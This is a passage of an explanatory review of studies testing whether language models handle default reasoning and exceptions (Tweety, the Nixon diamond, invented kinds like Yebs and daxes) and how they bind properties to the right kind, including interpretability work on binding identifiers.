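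## Testing whether an exception changes the conclusion

Someone who learns that penguins don't fly should change some conclusions about birds and keep others. A model can fail by ignoring the exception or by letting it affect unrelated conclusions.

### How default reasoning works

In classical logic, new information never undoes a conclusion. If "Socrates is mortal" follows from "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human", it still follows whatever else we learn. Logicians call this property monotonicity. With Γ and Δ as sets of premises and φ as a conclusion, it looks like this:

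if φ follows from Γ, then φ follows from Γ ∪ Δ

where Γ ∪ Δ contains the premises of both sets. Default reasoning doesn't have this property, which is why logicians also call it nonmonotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes arguments of this kind as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. The premises support the conclusion, though it may still be false.

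In the Tweety example, learning that Tweety is a penguin removes the conclusion that he flies and supports the conclusion that he doesn't. The generics "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" now both apply to him, and they conflict. The second takes precedence because penguins are a subkind of birds, and information about a subkind overrides information about the larger kind. Logicians call this the Penguin Principle. "Birds fly" remains true, but we can no longer use it to predict whether Tweety flies. If the premise had been "all birds fly", the premises would contradict each other.

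The principle doesn't help when neither kind contains the other. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. "Quakers are pacifists" suggests that he was a pacifist, and "Republicans are not pacifists" suggests that he wasn't. The usual answer to this puzzle, known as the Nixon diamond, is to draw no conclusion about whether he was a pacifist. In an extended version, Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and both doves and hawks are politically active. We can conclude that Nixon was politically active without knowing whether he was a dove or a hawk.

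An exception also shouldn't change conclusions about unrelated cases. If heavy blocks are normally on the table, and blocks A and B are heavy, then learning that A is not on the table gives us no reason to doubt that B is. But people don't always reason this way. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite research by Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier in which people often resisted a default conclusion about an individual that was already an exception to another default. Logicians would conclude that Fido, a three-legged dog, is hairy because dogs are hairy, but people may be more hesitant.

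### Asking about "birds fly" a second time

In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Alina Leidinger, Robert van Rooij and Ekaterina Shutova tested whether an exception makes a model give up the generic itself. They used seven open-weight models released in 2023. Each prompt contained the question of whether "birds fly" is true, followed by the answer "yes". The next message contained an exception, an instantiation or an irrelevant fact, followed by the same question. The researchers worded the question in three ways and took the majority answer.

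One set of items contained everyday generics, and for each model, the researchers kept only those it had accepted when first asked (1,245 to 2,244 items). The other set contained 260 abstract pairs, such as "birds have property P" and "eagles do not have property P".

Agreement fell in every model, on both sets, after each of the three types of sentence. After an exception, it fell to zero in four models on the abstract set. After an instantiation, it stayed above 90 percent in only three models on that set and fell below 10 percent in Mixtral. After an irrelevant sentence, it fell below 50 percent in four models on the everyday set and below 20 percent in five on the abstract set, and only OpenHermes stayed above 85 percent on both.

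The paper says the models' response to exceptions matches human nonmonotonic reasoning. But it also says that people still accept "birds fly" after hearing about penguins, while a classical reasoner would reject the generalization. By that standard, the models that changed their answers behaved like classical reasoners. In default reasoning, learning that Tweety is a penguin leads a reasoner to withdraw the conclusion that Tweety flies, but the study didn't ask about Tweety.

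The abstract items are harder to judge. Nobody knows whether birds have "property P", and the earlier "yes" was part of the prompt. If all we know is that eagles lack the property, it seems reasonable to doubt that birds in general have it.

Repeating the question may also have prompted the models to change their answers, since asking again suggests that the first answer was unsatisfactory. To check this, the researchers also put the added sentence and the question in a single message, with no earlier answer. Agreement still mostly fell, so repetition can't be the whole explanation, though it may explain much of the result for OpenHermes. When the question was repeated, OpenHermes kept accepting the abstract generics about birds and mammals after any supporting or irrelevant sentence, but rejected them after an exception. When the question was asked only once, OpenHermes was the only model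 whose agreement on the abstract set did not drop considerably after an exception.

Another problem is that the researchers removed every everyday generic that the model rejected. Agreement therefore started at 100 percent, and any instability in the model's answers could only lower it. When they tested the rejected generics, agreement rose, even after exceptions and irrelevant sentences. An exception to "birds fly" can't be a good reason to start believing it, so much of the movement in both directions probably came from models giving unstable answers when the prompt changed. A better measure of the exception's effect is how much further agreement falls after an exception than after an irrelevant sentence.

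### Whether a Yeb has horns

Allaway and colleagues instead asked about a new member of the kind. They built 8,000 questions from 1,000 generics about animals, using invented words for the new members. A typical question was whether "a Yeb has horns" logically follows from "sheep have horns" and "a Yeb is a sheep". Another version used the conclusion "a Yeb does not have horns". Half of the questions had an extra step, such as "a Yeb is a bighorn sheep" and "a bighorn sheep is a sheep".

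The score was the share of answers that supported inheritance, meaning "yes" to the positive conclusion or "no" to the negative one. Without an exception, Allaway and colleagues report an average of 94.8 percent across GPT-3.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, though the figures in their table average 94.5. When they added an exception, for example that sheep that have had their horns removed for safety reasons don't have horns, the scores fell to 27 percent for GPT-3.5, 36 percent for GPT-3 and 85 percent for GPT-4.

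The question was whether the conclusion "logically follows", wording that Allaway and colleagues chose to ask for deduction. "Sheep have horns" allows for hornless sheep, so neither conclusion about the Yeb follows deductively, with or without the exception. Although the exception seems to have made two of the models abandon a good default, they may have been answering the question correctly. A model that always answered "no" for this reason would score zero on the positive questions and 100 percent on the negative ones, or 50 percent overall, the same as a model that applied the default half the time.

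Separating the two questions makes the results clearer. These are the answers when the premises included an exception.

| | "Yes" to "a Yeb has horns" | "Yes" to "a Yeb does not have horns" | Inheritance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by deduction | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Correct by default reasoning | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-3 | 16% | 45% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 73% | 4% | 85% |

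Accepting that the Yeb has no horns is wrong by either standard, because nothing in the premises implies that it is one of the sheep without horns. GPT-3.5 accepted this kind of conclusion on 58 percent of the questions with an exception, up from 11 percent without one, while GPT-4 almost never did. These answers are better evidence of a reasoning error than the overall score.

Allaway and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that GPT-3.5 may have picked up a human habit. In conversation, people assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant, so someone who brings up hornless sheep while discussing a Yeb may be hinting that the Yeb is one of them. The choice and number of exceptions also affect whether people think a new member of a category inherits a property. This habit could make GPT-3.5 less likely to say that the Yeb has horns, but the conclusion that it has none is much stronger.

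### Twenty patterns and 28 models

Kirkpatrick and Sterken's test covers many more types of inference, including the Tweety cases and the Nixon diamond. They wrote 20 examples of each pattern, with help from a language model, and matched them with versions about invented kinds such as "zarpies". A typical question was whether we can "defeasibly infer" that David has a tail from "dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog". They took the correct answers from the literature on logic rather than from a survey of ordinary people.

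On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 and one version of GPT-4 93.5. Seven of the 28 models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and three Code Llama models scored below 25. The pattern of "yes" answers was nearly the same for real and invented kinds, with a correlation of 0.95, so the good scores can't come from remembering facts about real kinds such as dogs.

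Some patterns were harder than others. Claude models scored above 80 percent on the Nixon diamond, but scores in the GPT-4 family ranged from below chance to 100 percent.

The wording of the question also had a large effect. Replacing "defeasibly infer" with "defeasibly conclude" in the example about heavy blocks left the results almost unchanged. But when the researchers put the premises into an "if" clause and asked whether it was "reasonable to conclude" the rest, the results did not correlate with the original ones (−0.05). A model that does well on one wording may do badly on another, so the ranking of models depends partly on the use of "defeasibly", an uncommon technical term.

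Among models that had scored above 75 percent without written reasoning, adding it lowered scores by an average of 11 points, but the effect varied widely. Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and Yi 34B lost between 33 and 42 points each, while the other 15 models lost less than 6 on average. Four models improved, including one version of GPT-4o that gained 17 points.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken read some of the wrong answers to see what went wrong. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash considered whether Henry the hummingbird drinks nectar, given that another hummingbird doesn't. The model wrote that Henry probably does, added that this could turn out to be false, and answered "no". Its reasoning about Henry was fine, but it treated the possibility of being wrong as a reason not to draw a default conclusion. In another example, GPT-4 misread "snerfs are happy" as a claim about all snerfs, but its final answer matched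 the key, so grading only the final answers would miss the mistake.

### Does adding "all" make a difference?

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also claim that most models fail to distinguish default conclusions from deductive ones, or generics from universals. They used eight of the patterns in three versions. For the simplest pattern, the questions and correct answers were:

- From "dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog", can we defeasibly infer that David has a tail? (Yes.)
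- From the same premises, does it deductively follow that David has a tail? (No.)
- From "all dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog", does it deductively follow that David has a tail? (Yes.)

Models that were more accurate on the second version tended to be less accurate on the first and third, with correlations of −0.65 and −0.58 respectively. Kirkpatrick and Sterken conclude that the models systematically confuse the different types of question.

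Negative correlations are weak evidence for this, because a bias toward answering "yes" would also produce them. Here are three imaginary models whose answers don't depend on the question.

| How often the model says "yes" | Accuracy on the first version | Accuracy on the second | Accuracy on the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

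Both correlations are −1 here, although none of these models' answers depend on anything about dogs or the word "all". The one pattern with a positive correlation between the first two versions also fits this explanation. Its premises state that Tweety doesn't fly, so "no" is correct in both versions, and a model that tends to say "no" does well on both. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that some models may have been defaulting to "yes".

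Several of the "all" questions are also faulty. One has the contradictory premises that all heavy blocks are on the table, that A and B are heavy, and that A is not on the table. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "yes" is correct, but a sensible person might say "no". Three of the eight patterns become contradictory in this way, and a fourth nearly does because one of its premises is that block A may be an exception to a rule about all blocks. Average accuracy on these four "all" versions was between 7 and 38 percent, compared with 65 to 75 percent on the other four.

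The averages for the four sound patterns are more informative than the correlations. Since models could answer only "yes" or "no", we can work out how often they said "yes" to each version.

| Premises and conclusion | Generic, "defeasibly infer" | Generic, "deductively follow" | "All", "deductively follow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly, Tweety is a bird; so Tweety flies | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| Adults have driving licences, Mary has none; so Mary isn't an adult | 80% | 66% | 69% |
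| Birds fly, Tweety is a bird and a sparrow; so Tweety flies | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| Birds fly, whales swim, Tweety is a bird; so Tweety flies | 73% | 70% | 65% |

Adding "all" made almost no difference to the answers, although it should have changed them from "no" to "yes". This is good evidence that these models, on average, didn't use the distinction between generics and universals in this task. They may have read "dogs" as "all dogs", but they may instead have understood "deductively follow" loosely, or answered "yes" to anything that sounded plausible. An average over 28 models could also hide a few that got every version right. The two newer Qwen models in *Bears, all bears, and some bears* did respond differently to "bears" and "all bears", in a task where the only question was what was true of one bear.

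### Stronger, weaker or no change

In *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, Allaway and McKeown (2025) asked models whether new information strengthens a conclusion, weakens it or has no effect, because a yes-or-no question can't show whether an exception has made a model less confident in a conclusion it still accepts. They generated about 95,000 questions from about 8,000 generics. In one example, the premises are "cats sleep in trees" and "a Wumox is a cat", and the conclusion is that Wumoxes sleep in trees.

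| New information | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Leopards are cats and sleep in trees | strengthens |
| Koalas are not cats and sleep in trees | strengthens |
| Cheetahs are cats and do not sleep in trees | weakens |
| Dogs are not cats and do not sleep in trees | no effect |
| Cats sleep in beds | no effect |

The best of 12 models had an overall F1 score of about 0.64, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a model's answers of a given type that are correct with the share of the correct ones it finds. Models generally did better with information that strengthened the conclusion than with exceptions that weakened it. No model did well on all five types, and models often did poorly because they relied on knowledge of the world instead of the premises.

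The answer key is open to question, however. Allaway and McKeown count the koalas as support because people tend to find an argument stronger when its evidence is more varied. But if the habits of koalas are evidence about cats, it is hard to see why the habits of dogs are not. A model that treated both as relevant, or both as irrelevant, would be consistent but still lose points.

The cheetah question is sounder, and it also helps us interpret the Yeb question. Hearing about sheep without horns can reasonably make us a little less sure that a Yeb has horns, even though the default conclusion still holds. A model could therefore be right to answer "weakens" here and still expect the Yeb to have horns.

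### Models that reason before they answer

The studies by Leidinger, Allaway, Kirkpatrick and their colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, which newer ones have replaced. Those models' scores are useful for judging the tests but are weak evidence about current systems. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and several versions of Gemma 4. It also tested Qwen3-32B with its written reasoning, or "thinking", switched on and off.

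Each test is a conversation about invented things. It begins with general rules and a question, then adds one fact at a time and repeats the question after each. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". A program works out the correct answer each time. It lets information about a subkind override information about the kind, and returns "unknown" for conflicts like the Nixon diamond. The main set has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. Some are about inheritance, as with Tweety, and others are about chains of defaults, such as "red objects are generally cubic" followed by a rule about cubic objects.

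Sadhu and colleagues took cases where a model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after a fact that supported this answer with its accuracy after a fact that defeated it. A large gap means that the model was much less accurate after the defeating fact.

| Model | Gap on chains of defaults | Gap on inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 points | 25 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 points | 0 points |
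| Gemma 4 31B | 9 points | 25 points |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 67 points | 30 points |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 1 point | 7 points |

The two Qwen rows are the most useful because they compare the same model with and without thinking. Thinking nearly removed the gap, whereas written reasoning had lowered most of the good scores in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's study. One likely reason is that Qwen3 was trained to reason at length before answering, while the older models were only told to. The questions also differ, since models in the newer test didn't have to interpret the phrase "defeasibly infer".

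GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, yet it was right only 20 percent of the time after a defeating fact in the chains. It correctly labelled 95 percent of the same facts as weakening the conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues take such results to mean that models recognize the weakening but don't revise their answers. The scoring may explain them instead. Suppose red objects are generally cubic and cubic objects are generally heavy, and we learn that a certain red object isn't cubic. We no longer have a reason to think it's heavy, but we have no reason to think it isn't, so "unknown" seems the best answer. The answer key appears to require "no" when a fact breaks a chain like this. GPT-5-mini kept its first answer in only 2 percent of the conversations in which the correct answer changed, so it may often have moved from "yes" to "unknown" and been marked wrong.

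This problem affects the inheritance results less, and they are closer to the question about penguins. GPT-5-mini made almost no errors there after a defeating fact. GPT-5.1 did worse, but when a new fact was irrelevant because it concerned a different branch of the family tree, it wrongly changed its answer less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the older and much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. So not all models show the instability that Leidinger and colleagues found after irrelevant sentences.

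*ABD* (2026) sets a harder task, in which the model is given several small worlds where some observations conflict with a default rule, and has to write a logical formula that identifies the exceptions. The stronger of the eleven models tested wrote valid formulas so often that validity alone did not separate them. The test therefore also rewards formulas that mark fewer cases as exceptions.

The rules in both of these newer tests are more explicit than those in everyday speech. The chains in Sadhu and colleagues' test use the word "generally", and *ABD* uses formal logic. A model that handles "red objects are generally cubic" correctly might still misread "birds fly", which has no word to signal that exceptions are possible.

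## Testing whether a property is attached to the right kind

Someone who hears about a robin and a penguin and mixes up which is which will draw wrong conclusions about both, even if they know a lot about birds. Language models can also mix them up, and this is easy to mistake for ignorance about penguins.

### What the model learned and what the prompt adds

To answer the prompt "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Can a dax fly?", a model needs to have learned in training that robins fly and penguins don't. Those associations are in its parameters and are the same for every prompt. The link between "dax" and "penguin" exists only in this prompt, so the model has to track it in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

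A wrong "yes" could come from a failure of either kind of binding, and two more questions can help show which. Asking "Can penguins fly?" in a separate prompt checks what the model learned. Asking "What is a dax?" after the same two sentences checks whether it kept track of the prompt. If the model answers both correctly but still says that a dax can fly, it has failed to combine the two facts.

### The three stages of COMPS

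COMPS, the collection in which Misra and colleagues paired zebras with horses and deer, has three stages. Each one removes an easier way of getting the right answer. In every stage, a model gets an item right if

log P(property | text ending in the right subject) > log P(property | text ending in the wrong subject)

Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right, and guessing gives 50 percent. Here are the log-probabilities of "has hooves" for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was the largest of the 22 models in the main test.

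| Stage | Text before "has hooves" | Right subject | Wrong subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A horse / A dog | −3.83 | −4.96 |
| 2 | A fep is a horse (or: a dog). Therefore, a fep | −2.15 | −3.39 |
| 3, dog first | A wug is a dog. A fep is a horse. Therefore, a fep / a wug | −2.92 | −2.90 |
| 3, dog second | A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a fep / a wug | −3.62 | −3.09 |

If these are natural logarithms, "has hooves" is about three times as probable after "a horse" as after "a dog", and the second stage gives a similar ratio. In the third stage, GPT-J gets both versions wrong. When the dog comes first, the two probabilities are nearly equal, but when it comes second, "has hooves" is 1.7 times as probable after the wrong name as after the right one. The accuracy score counts both errors equally.

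The first stage has 49,280 pairs covering 3,645 properties. Models usually chose correctly when the wrong kind was random, such as a bottle for "can breathe". Their accuracy fell by up to 25 percentage points when the wrong kind was similar to the right one, such as a shark in place of a walrus for "is a mammal". GPT-J scored at most 76 percent against similar kinds, not much more than the weakest model's 71 percent against random kinds. The similar kinds test whether a model can do more than tell animals from household objects.

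The second stage moves the property to an invented name, so that a memorized sentence like "horses have hooves" isn't enough to answer correctly. It covers only animals, with 13,888 pairs. Average accuracy was 68.9 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for the same animals in the first stage.

That looks like property inheritance, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, "horse" and "hooves" still appear in the same text, so a model could pass just by associating the two words. Second, when models got the first-stage version of an item wrong, they still got the second-stage version right 41.3 percent of the time. A model that wrongly prefers "a dog has hooves", and consistently carries that mistake over to feps, should get none of these right.

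The third stage puts both animals in the text. The two versions then differ only in the name before the property, so an association between horses and hooves favours neither version. To do well, a model has to keep track of which name goes with which animal.

On average, the models did little better than guessing on this task, scoring 53.2 percent over both sentence orders. They scored 59.2 percent when the distractor (the sentence about the dog) came first, and 47.2 percent when it came second, right before the conclusion.

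Some models did much worse than chance. GPT-J scored only 23.8 percent with the distractor second, even on items whose first-stage version it had answered correctly. Among models that process text from left to right, as GPT-J does, the larger ones did worse in this condition. A score so far below 50 percent requires a consistent mistake, most likely attaching the property to the nearest name. A model that always did that would score 100 percent with the distractor first and zero with it second, so its score on a test that used only one order would depend entirely on which order was chosen.

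Making the models larger didn't solve the problem at the time. Misra and colleagues tested GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, on a sample of 1,200 pairs per condition. Every version scored below chance when the distractor came second. Further training on code and human-written demonstrations brought no clear improvement, although the largest versions were right on about 91 percent of the second-stage items.

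COMPS reports no human scores and acknowledges that people may be distracted too. The third stage is probably easy for someone who can reread the sentences, but the models' scores alone don't establish a gap between models and people.

### Showing the model what to do

People in an experiment normally get instructions and a few practice items, but the models in the COMPS study got neither. In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) repeated the third stage on 12 models with zero to six solved examples in the prompt. The animals, properties and invented names in the examples differed from those in the test items.

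If the right name comes first in every solved example, a model may learn to pick the first name regardless of the animals. The researchers therefore made one set of examples with the right name always first and another with it always last. They tested each set on some items where choosing by position gave the right answer and others where it gave the wrong one. A model that had learned about the animals would do equally well on both kinds of item.

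Without examples, the models that had no instruction tuning again performed at chance on average. With examples and instructions, many of them improved to about the level they had reached with the familiar animals alone. Much of the original failure therefore seems to come from how the test presented the task, since the models could connect a new name to the right animal once the prompt showed what kind of answer was wanted.

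The improvement mostly disappeared when the researchers asked a question instead. For example, they wrote that a wug is a beaver and a dax is a gorilla, then asked which of the two has a flat tail.

Several models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, now followed the position of the right name in the examples and sometimes scored below chance when that rule gave the wrong answer. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B did better. Misra and colleagues had expected the two versions to differ, because the answer here is one of the two names, so a rule like "pick the first name" can produce it directly. Such a rule is harder to apply in the original version, where the model has to predict a property.

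The four instruction-tuned models scored above chance on both versions. But one of them, OLMo 7B Instruct, tended to choose the first name in the question version, even after examples in which the right name always came last. GPT-J had shown the opposite tendency, so no single sentence order is fair to every model.

*Baby Scale* (2026) uses COMPS as one of its tests of small models trained on the language that individual children hear.

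### Does inheritance follow membership or similarity?

A model can apply a property of birds to robins because robins are birds, or because "robin" and "bird" are similar in meaning. The two explanations usually predict the same answer, but they predict different answers for penguins, which are birds but not very typical ones, and for bees, which fly but aren't birds.

*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tested this on four instruction-tuned models. A typical question was whether robins are "daxable", an invented property, given that birds are. One of the study's two similarity measures was based on which of three things people chose as the odd one out. By that measure, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82).

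The models gave the answer that fits category membership on 79 to 90 percent of questions, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. They also rarely said "yes" when asked about a different property, such as whether robins "have feps", so they weren't answering "yes" to any statement about robins.

The probability of "yes" also correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68 on the odd-one-out measure, but the choice of questions would produce much of this correlation anyway. Half of the questions were about members of the category, a quarter about similar outsiders and a quarter about very different things. Suppose that the members and the similar outsiders are all equally similar to the category, and that a model says "yes" to every member and "no" to everything else. Its answers would have a correlation of about 0.58 with similarity, even though they depend only on membership.

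A better comparison is between members of the same category. The models leaned towards "yes" for both typical and atypical members, but more strongly for typical ones. They usually leaned towards "no" for non-members, with Llama 3 8B the main exception. So membership seems to determine which answer a model favours, while similarity affects how strongly it favours it. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a similar pattern in people, from work by the psychologist Steven Sloman. His participants were more willing to extend a property of birds to robins than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds.

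They also looked for the part of a model's internal state that represents whether one thing is a kind of another. When they replaced this part with the same part from a different prompt, the answer changed as expected in 80 to 85 percent of cases. The rate fell to 63 to 67 percent on questions where membership and the odd-one-out measure disagreed. The researchers conclude that the models don't separate the two kinds of information. Some of the drop may instead occur because models probably already make more mistakes on these questions.

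A model that correctly rejects "penguins fly" may do so because it has learned that they don't, or partly because it generally attributes fewer of birds' properties to atypical birds. Asking whether penguins are daxable would help distinguish these explanations, because there is as much reason to attribute an unknown property of birds to penguins as to robins.

### How models label the pairs

The tests so far compare a model's answers, but researchers can also change its activations and see which property it then gives to which thing. Feng and Steinhardt did this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), using prompts stating that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model has to connect Bob to Thailand using the prompt and Thailand to Bangkok using what it learned in training. The question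 about the dax also requires combining the prompt with knowledge from training.

They propose that the model gives the two halves of each pair matching labels, which they call binding identifiers. To find out where Bob lives, it looks for the country whose label matches Bob's. If k is the number of the pair, the activations are

- at a name: vector for the name + name label k
- at a country: vector for the country + country label k

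This theory is easy to test. If we swap the labels of France and Thailand but leave the countries unchanged, the model should answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

The researchers estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over 500 samples. They then exchanged the countries' labels by adding this difference to one country's representation and subtracting it from the other's. Accuracy in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from at least 99 percent to 3 percent or less. Exchanging the names' labels had the same effect. Exchanging both sets restored accuracy to at least 97 percent, as expected. Random changes of the same size had no effect. These results are strong evidence that the model used the labels to answer.

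The labels aren't specific to countries. In prompts with three pairs, where guessing would give 33 percent, labels taken from a task about people's favourite foods gave 80 percent accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88 percent for the capitals task's own labels.

The answer depends on position as well as labels. Moving a country to a later position raised its probability whichever person it belonged to. The accuracies above include Feng and Steinhardt's correction for this, but an ordinary user gets the uncorrected answer. The same tendency may partly explain why GPT-J attached hooves to the nearest name.

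They also found that a different model, on a multiple-choice task, bound each letter directly to its option, without a separate label. A model may therefore use a different process when a test offers "A: can fly" and "B: cannot fly" than when it asks for the property in words.

### Finding the right pair in a longer list

Finding the answer is easy when there are only two pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", and found that models search for the answer in three ways at once: by its position in the list, by the word in the question, and by a direct pointer to the answer.

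To separate these, the researchers ran a model on two prompts and copied its activations at the last word of one into the other.

| | Original prompt | Prompt that supplied the activations |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

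The model should normally answer "tea" to the original question. If the copied activations mean "look in the second pair", it will answer "jam". If they mean "look for Ann", it will answer "ale", and if they point directly to "pie", it will answer "pie". The answer therefore shows which method the model used.

Position worked well near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, it explained only about 20 percent of the answers, because the signal for the tenth group, for example, also pointed to its neighbours. The other two methods had more influence there. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

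The researchers combined the methods in a formula. If the question picks out group p by position, group w by word and group d by direct pointer, the score of group i is

score(i) = a × N(i; p, σ²) + b × [i = w] + c × [i = d]

N is a bell curve centred on p. Its width, σ, is larger in the middle of the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights a, b and c come from fitting the formula to the model's answers, and b and c can vary with the group's place in the list.

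Suppose, using made-up numbers, that position gives the right group a score of 2.0 and the group beside it 1.8. Each group's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so position alone makes the right group only e^0.2, or about 1.2, times as likely as its neighbour. If matching the word adds 1.5 to the right group's score, that group becomes e^1.7, or about 5.5, times as likely.

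The formula's predictions for a small Gemma model scored about 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than treating every group as equally likely (0.50).

### How two kinds can get mixed up

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested names and objects, but their account suggests how a model could confuse two kinds. Suppose a prompt states:

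"Wugs eat moss. Daxes eat bark. What do daxes eat?"

A search by position goes to the second statement and finds "bark". With only two statements, this should rarely fail. But if the same two statements were in the middle of a long list of animals and their food, the position signal could easily point to the neighbouring statement, and the model would answer "moss".

A search by word looks for the food that the text connects with "daxes". This can fail if the text mentions daxes more than once. For example, "Wugs eat moss, which daxes avoid" also connects daxes with moss, so a model that responds weakly to "avoid" may give moss as the daxes' food.

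The direct pointer matters most when the answer comes before the kind named in the question, as in "Moss is the food of wugs. Bark is the food of daxes." The model processes "bark" before it reaches "daxes", so it can't store the name "daxes" at "bark". It has to store a pointer to "bark" at "daxes" and follow it back when asked what daxes eat. If an earlier step has mistakenly retrieved the pointer stored at "wugs", the model will answer "moss".

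This may also help explain why the question version of COMPS was harder. In "A wug is a beaver", the name comes before the animal. Predicting what a wug has requires going from the name to the animal, while answering "Which one has a flat tail?" requires going back from the animal to the name. Nobody seems to have checked whether models switch methods between the two versions.

With familiar kinds, a wrong answer could also come from what the model learned in training, which is why this example uses invented ones.

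### What the 2026 studies test

Most of the 2026 work on binding is about people and objects, not kinds. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models facts about what several people eat and found that the models locate a fact by its order of mention. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person mentioned but appears in the second fact. When the question was about someone in Carol's position, the activations in each of the three main models matched the pattern for the second fact in at least 96 percent of cases.

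Zhou also calculated the average difference in activations between questions about one fact and questions about another. Adding this difference to the activations for a new prompt with four facts made Qwen2.5 7B switch its answer to the intended fact 84 percent of the time. The figure was 54 percent for a Gemma model and 36 percent for a Llama model, so the method does not work reliably across models.

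This can still be consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving names around in the text made little difference. A model may assign binding identifiers in the order that names appear, and each name may keep its identifier when it is moved. An earlier study, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), supports this reading, since it found that models encode the order of entities and attributes and that changing this information changes the binding.

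Other studies examine different parts of this process. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses prompts about which box the jam is in to locate the searches by order and by word in the attention mechanism. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, identify a small group of attention heads that update a binding when the situation changes. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) repeats the exchange of labels using names that were left out of the estimation. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that a model trained only on text relied mainly on position, while one also trained on images relied mainly on matching content, a method that should work better for longer lists.

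*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many arbitrary pairs a model can handle. The threshold is the number of pairs at which accuracy falls below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy with a single pair. The median threshold was 3 for models built with older training methods and 16 for newer ones. Size may partly explain the difference, which wasn't detectable in a separate comparison of models with up to 3 billion parameters after controlling for size. A prompt that lists 20 animals may be testing how much a model can keep track of, so a tester interested in kinds should start with two animals.

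Two of the 2026 studies use invented kinds. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) tests whether a model recalls the features of nouns it learned in training and chooses the right shape for new ones. Each item is about a single noun, so the model has no second kind to confuse it with.

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, come closest to the question. They invented eight names and arranged them in a family tree, in which names on the same branch shared properties. They mixed sentences stating these properties into the training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. One further property appeared with only one name, "bisder", and the test was whether the model would extend it to "ruper", the nearest relative. The measure was

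advantage = log P(bisder's property | ruper) − average log P(properties of more distant names | ruper)

averaged over several sentence templates. The advantage was positive, so the models did extend properties along the branches of the tree. It vanished when the researchers removed the shared properties that defined the branches. With the same amount of training data, it was smaller in larger models, perhaps because they memorized each fact separately before they had much need for categories. When a prompt grouped the names differently from the training text, the models followed the prompt after enough examples.

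These results also show why good generalization and good binding can conflict. The training text never stated that rupers have the bisders' property. Giving it to them counts as success in this study, but in a test of binding it would count as attaching a property to the wrong kind. The tree had no exceptions, so nothing in the training text marked the rupers as one. A model that extended the properties of robins to penguins in the same way would correctly say that penguins have feathers but wrongly say that they can fly.

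None of these studies gives a model two kinds, one of them an exception, and checks whether it mixes them up. A tester could do so with a prompt like this:

"Robins have feps. Penguins have zups. A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Which does a dax have, feps or zups?"

The first two sentences, the next two sentences and the two options can each be reversed, which gives eight versions. A model that guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right, and one that always picks the property mentioned last will never do so. The tester can then ask whether a dax can fly. If a model passes all eight versions and still answers "yes", it has probably kept track of the dax, so the error is probably in what it learned about penguins or in how it used that knowledge.

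## Testing with pictures of atypical members

A picture can show an exception directly. A model shown a photo of a three-legged cat and asked how many legs it has can answer by counting, without knowing anything about cats. An answer of "four" suggests that the generic "cats have four legs" has overridden the evidence about this cat. The tests below use vision-language models. The "Bears" study did too, but it asked about an invented hormone, which a picture can't show.

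### Questions about the kind and about the individual

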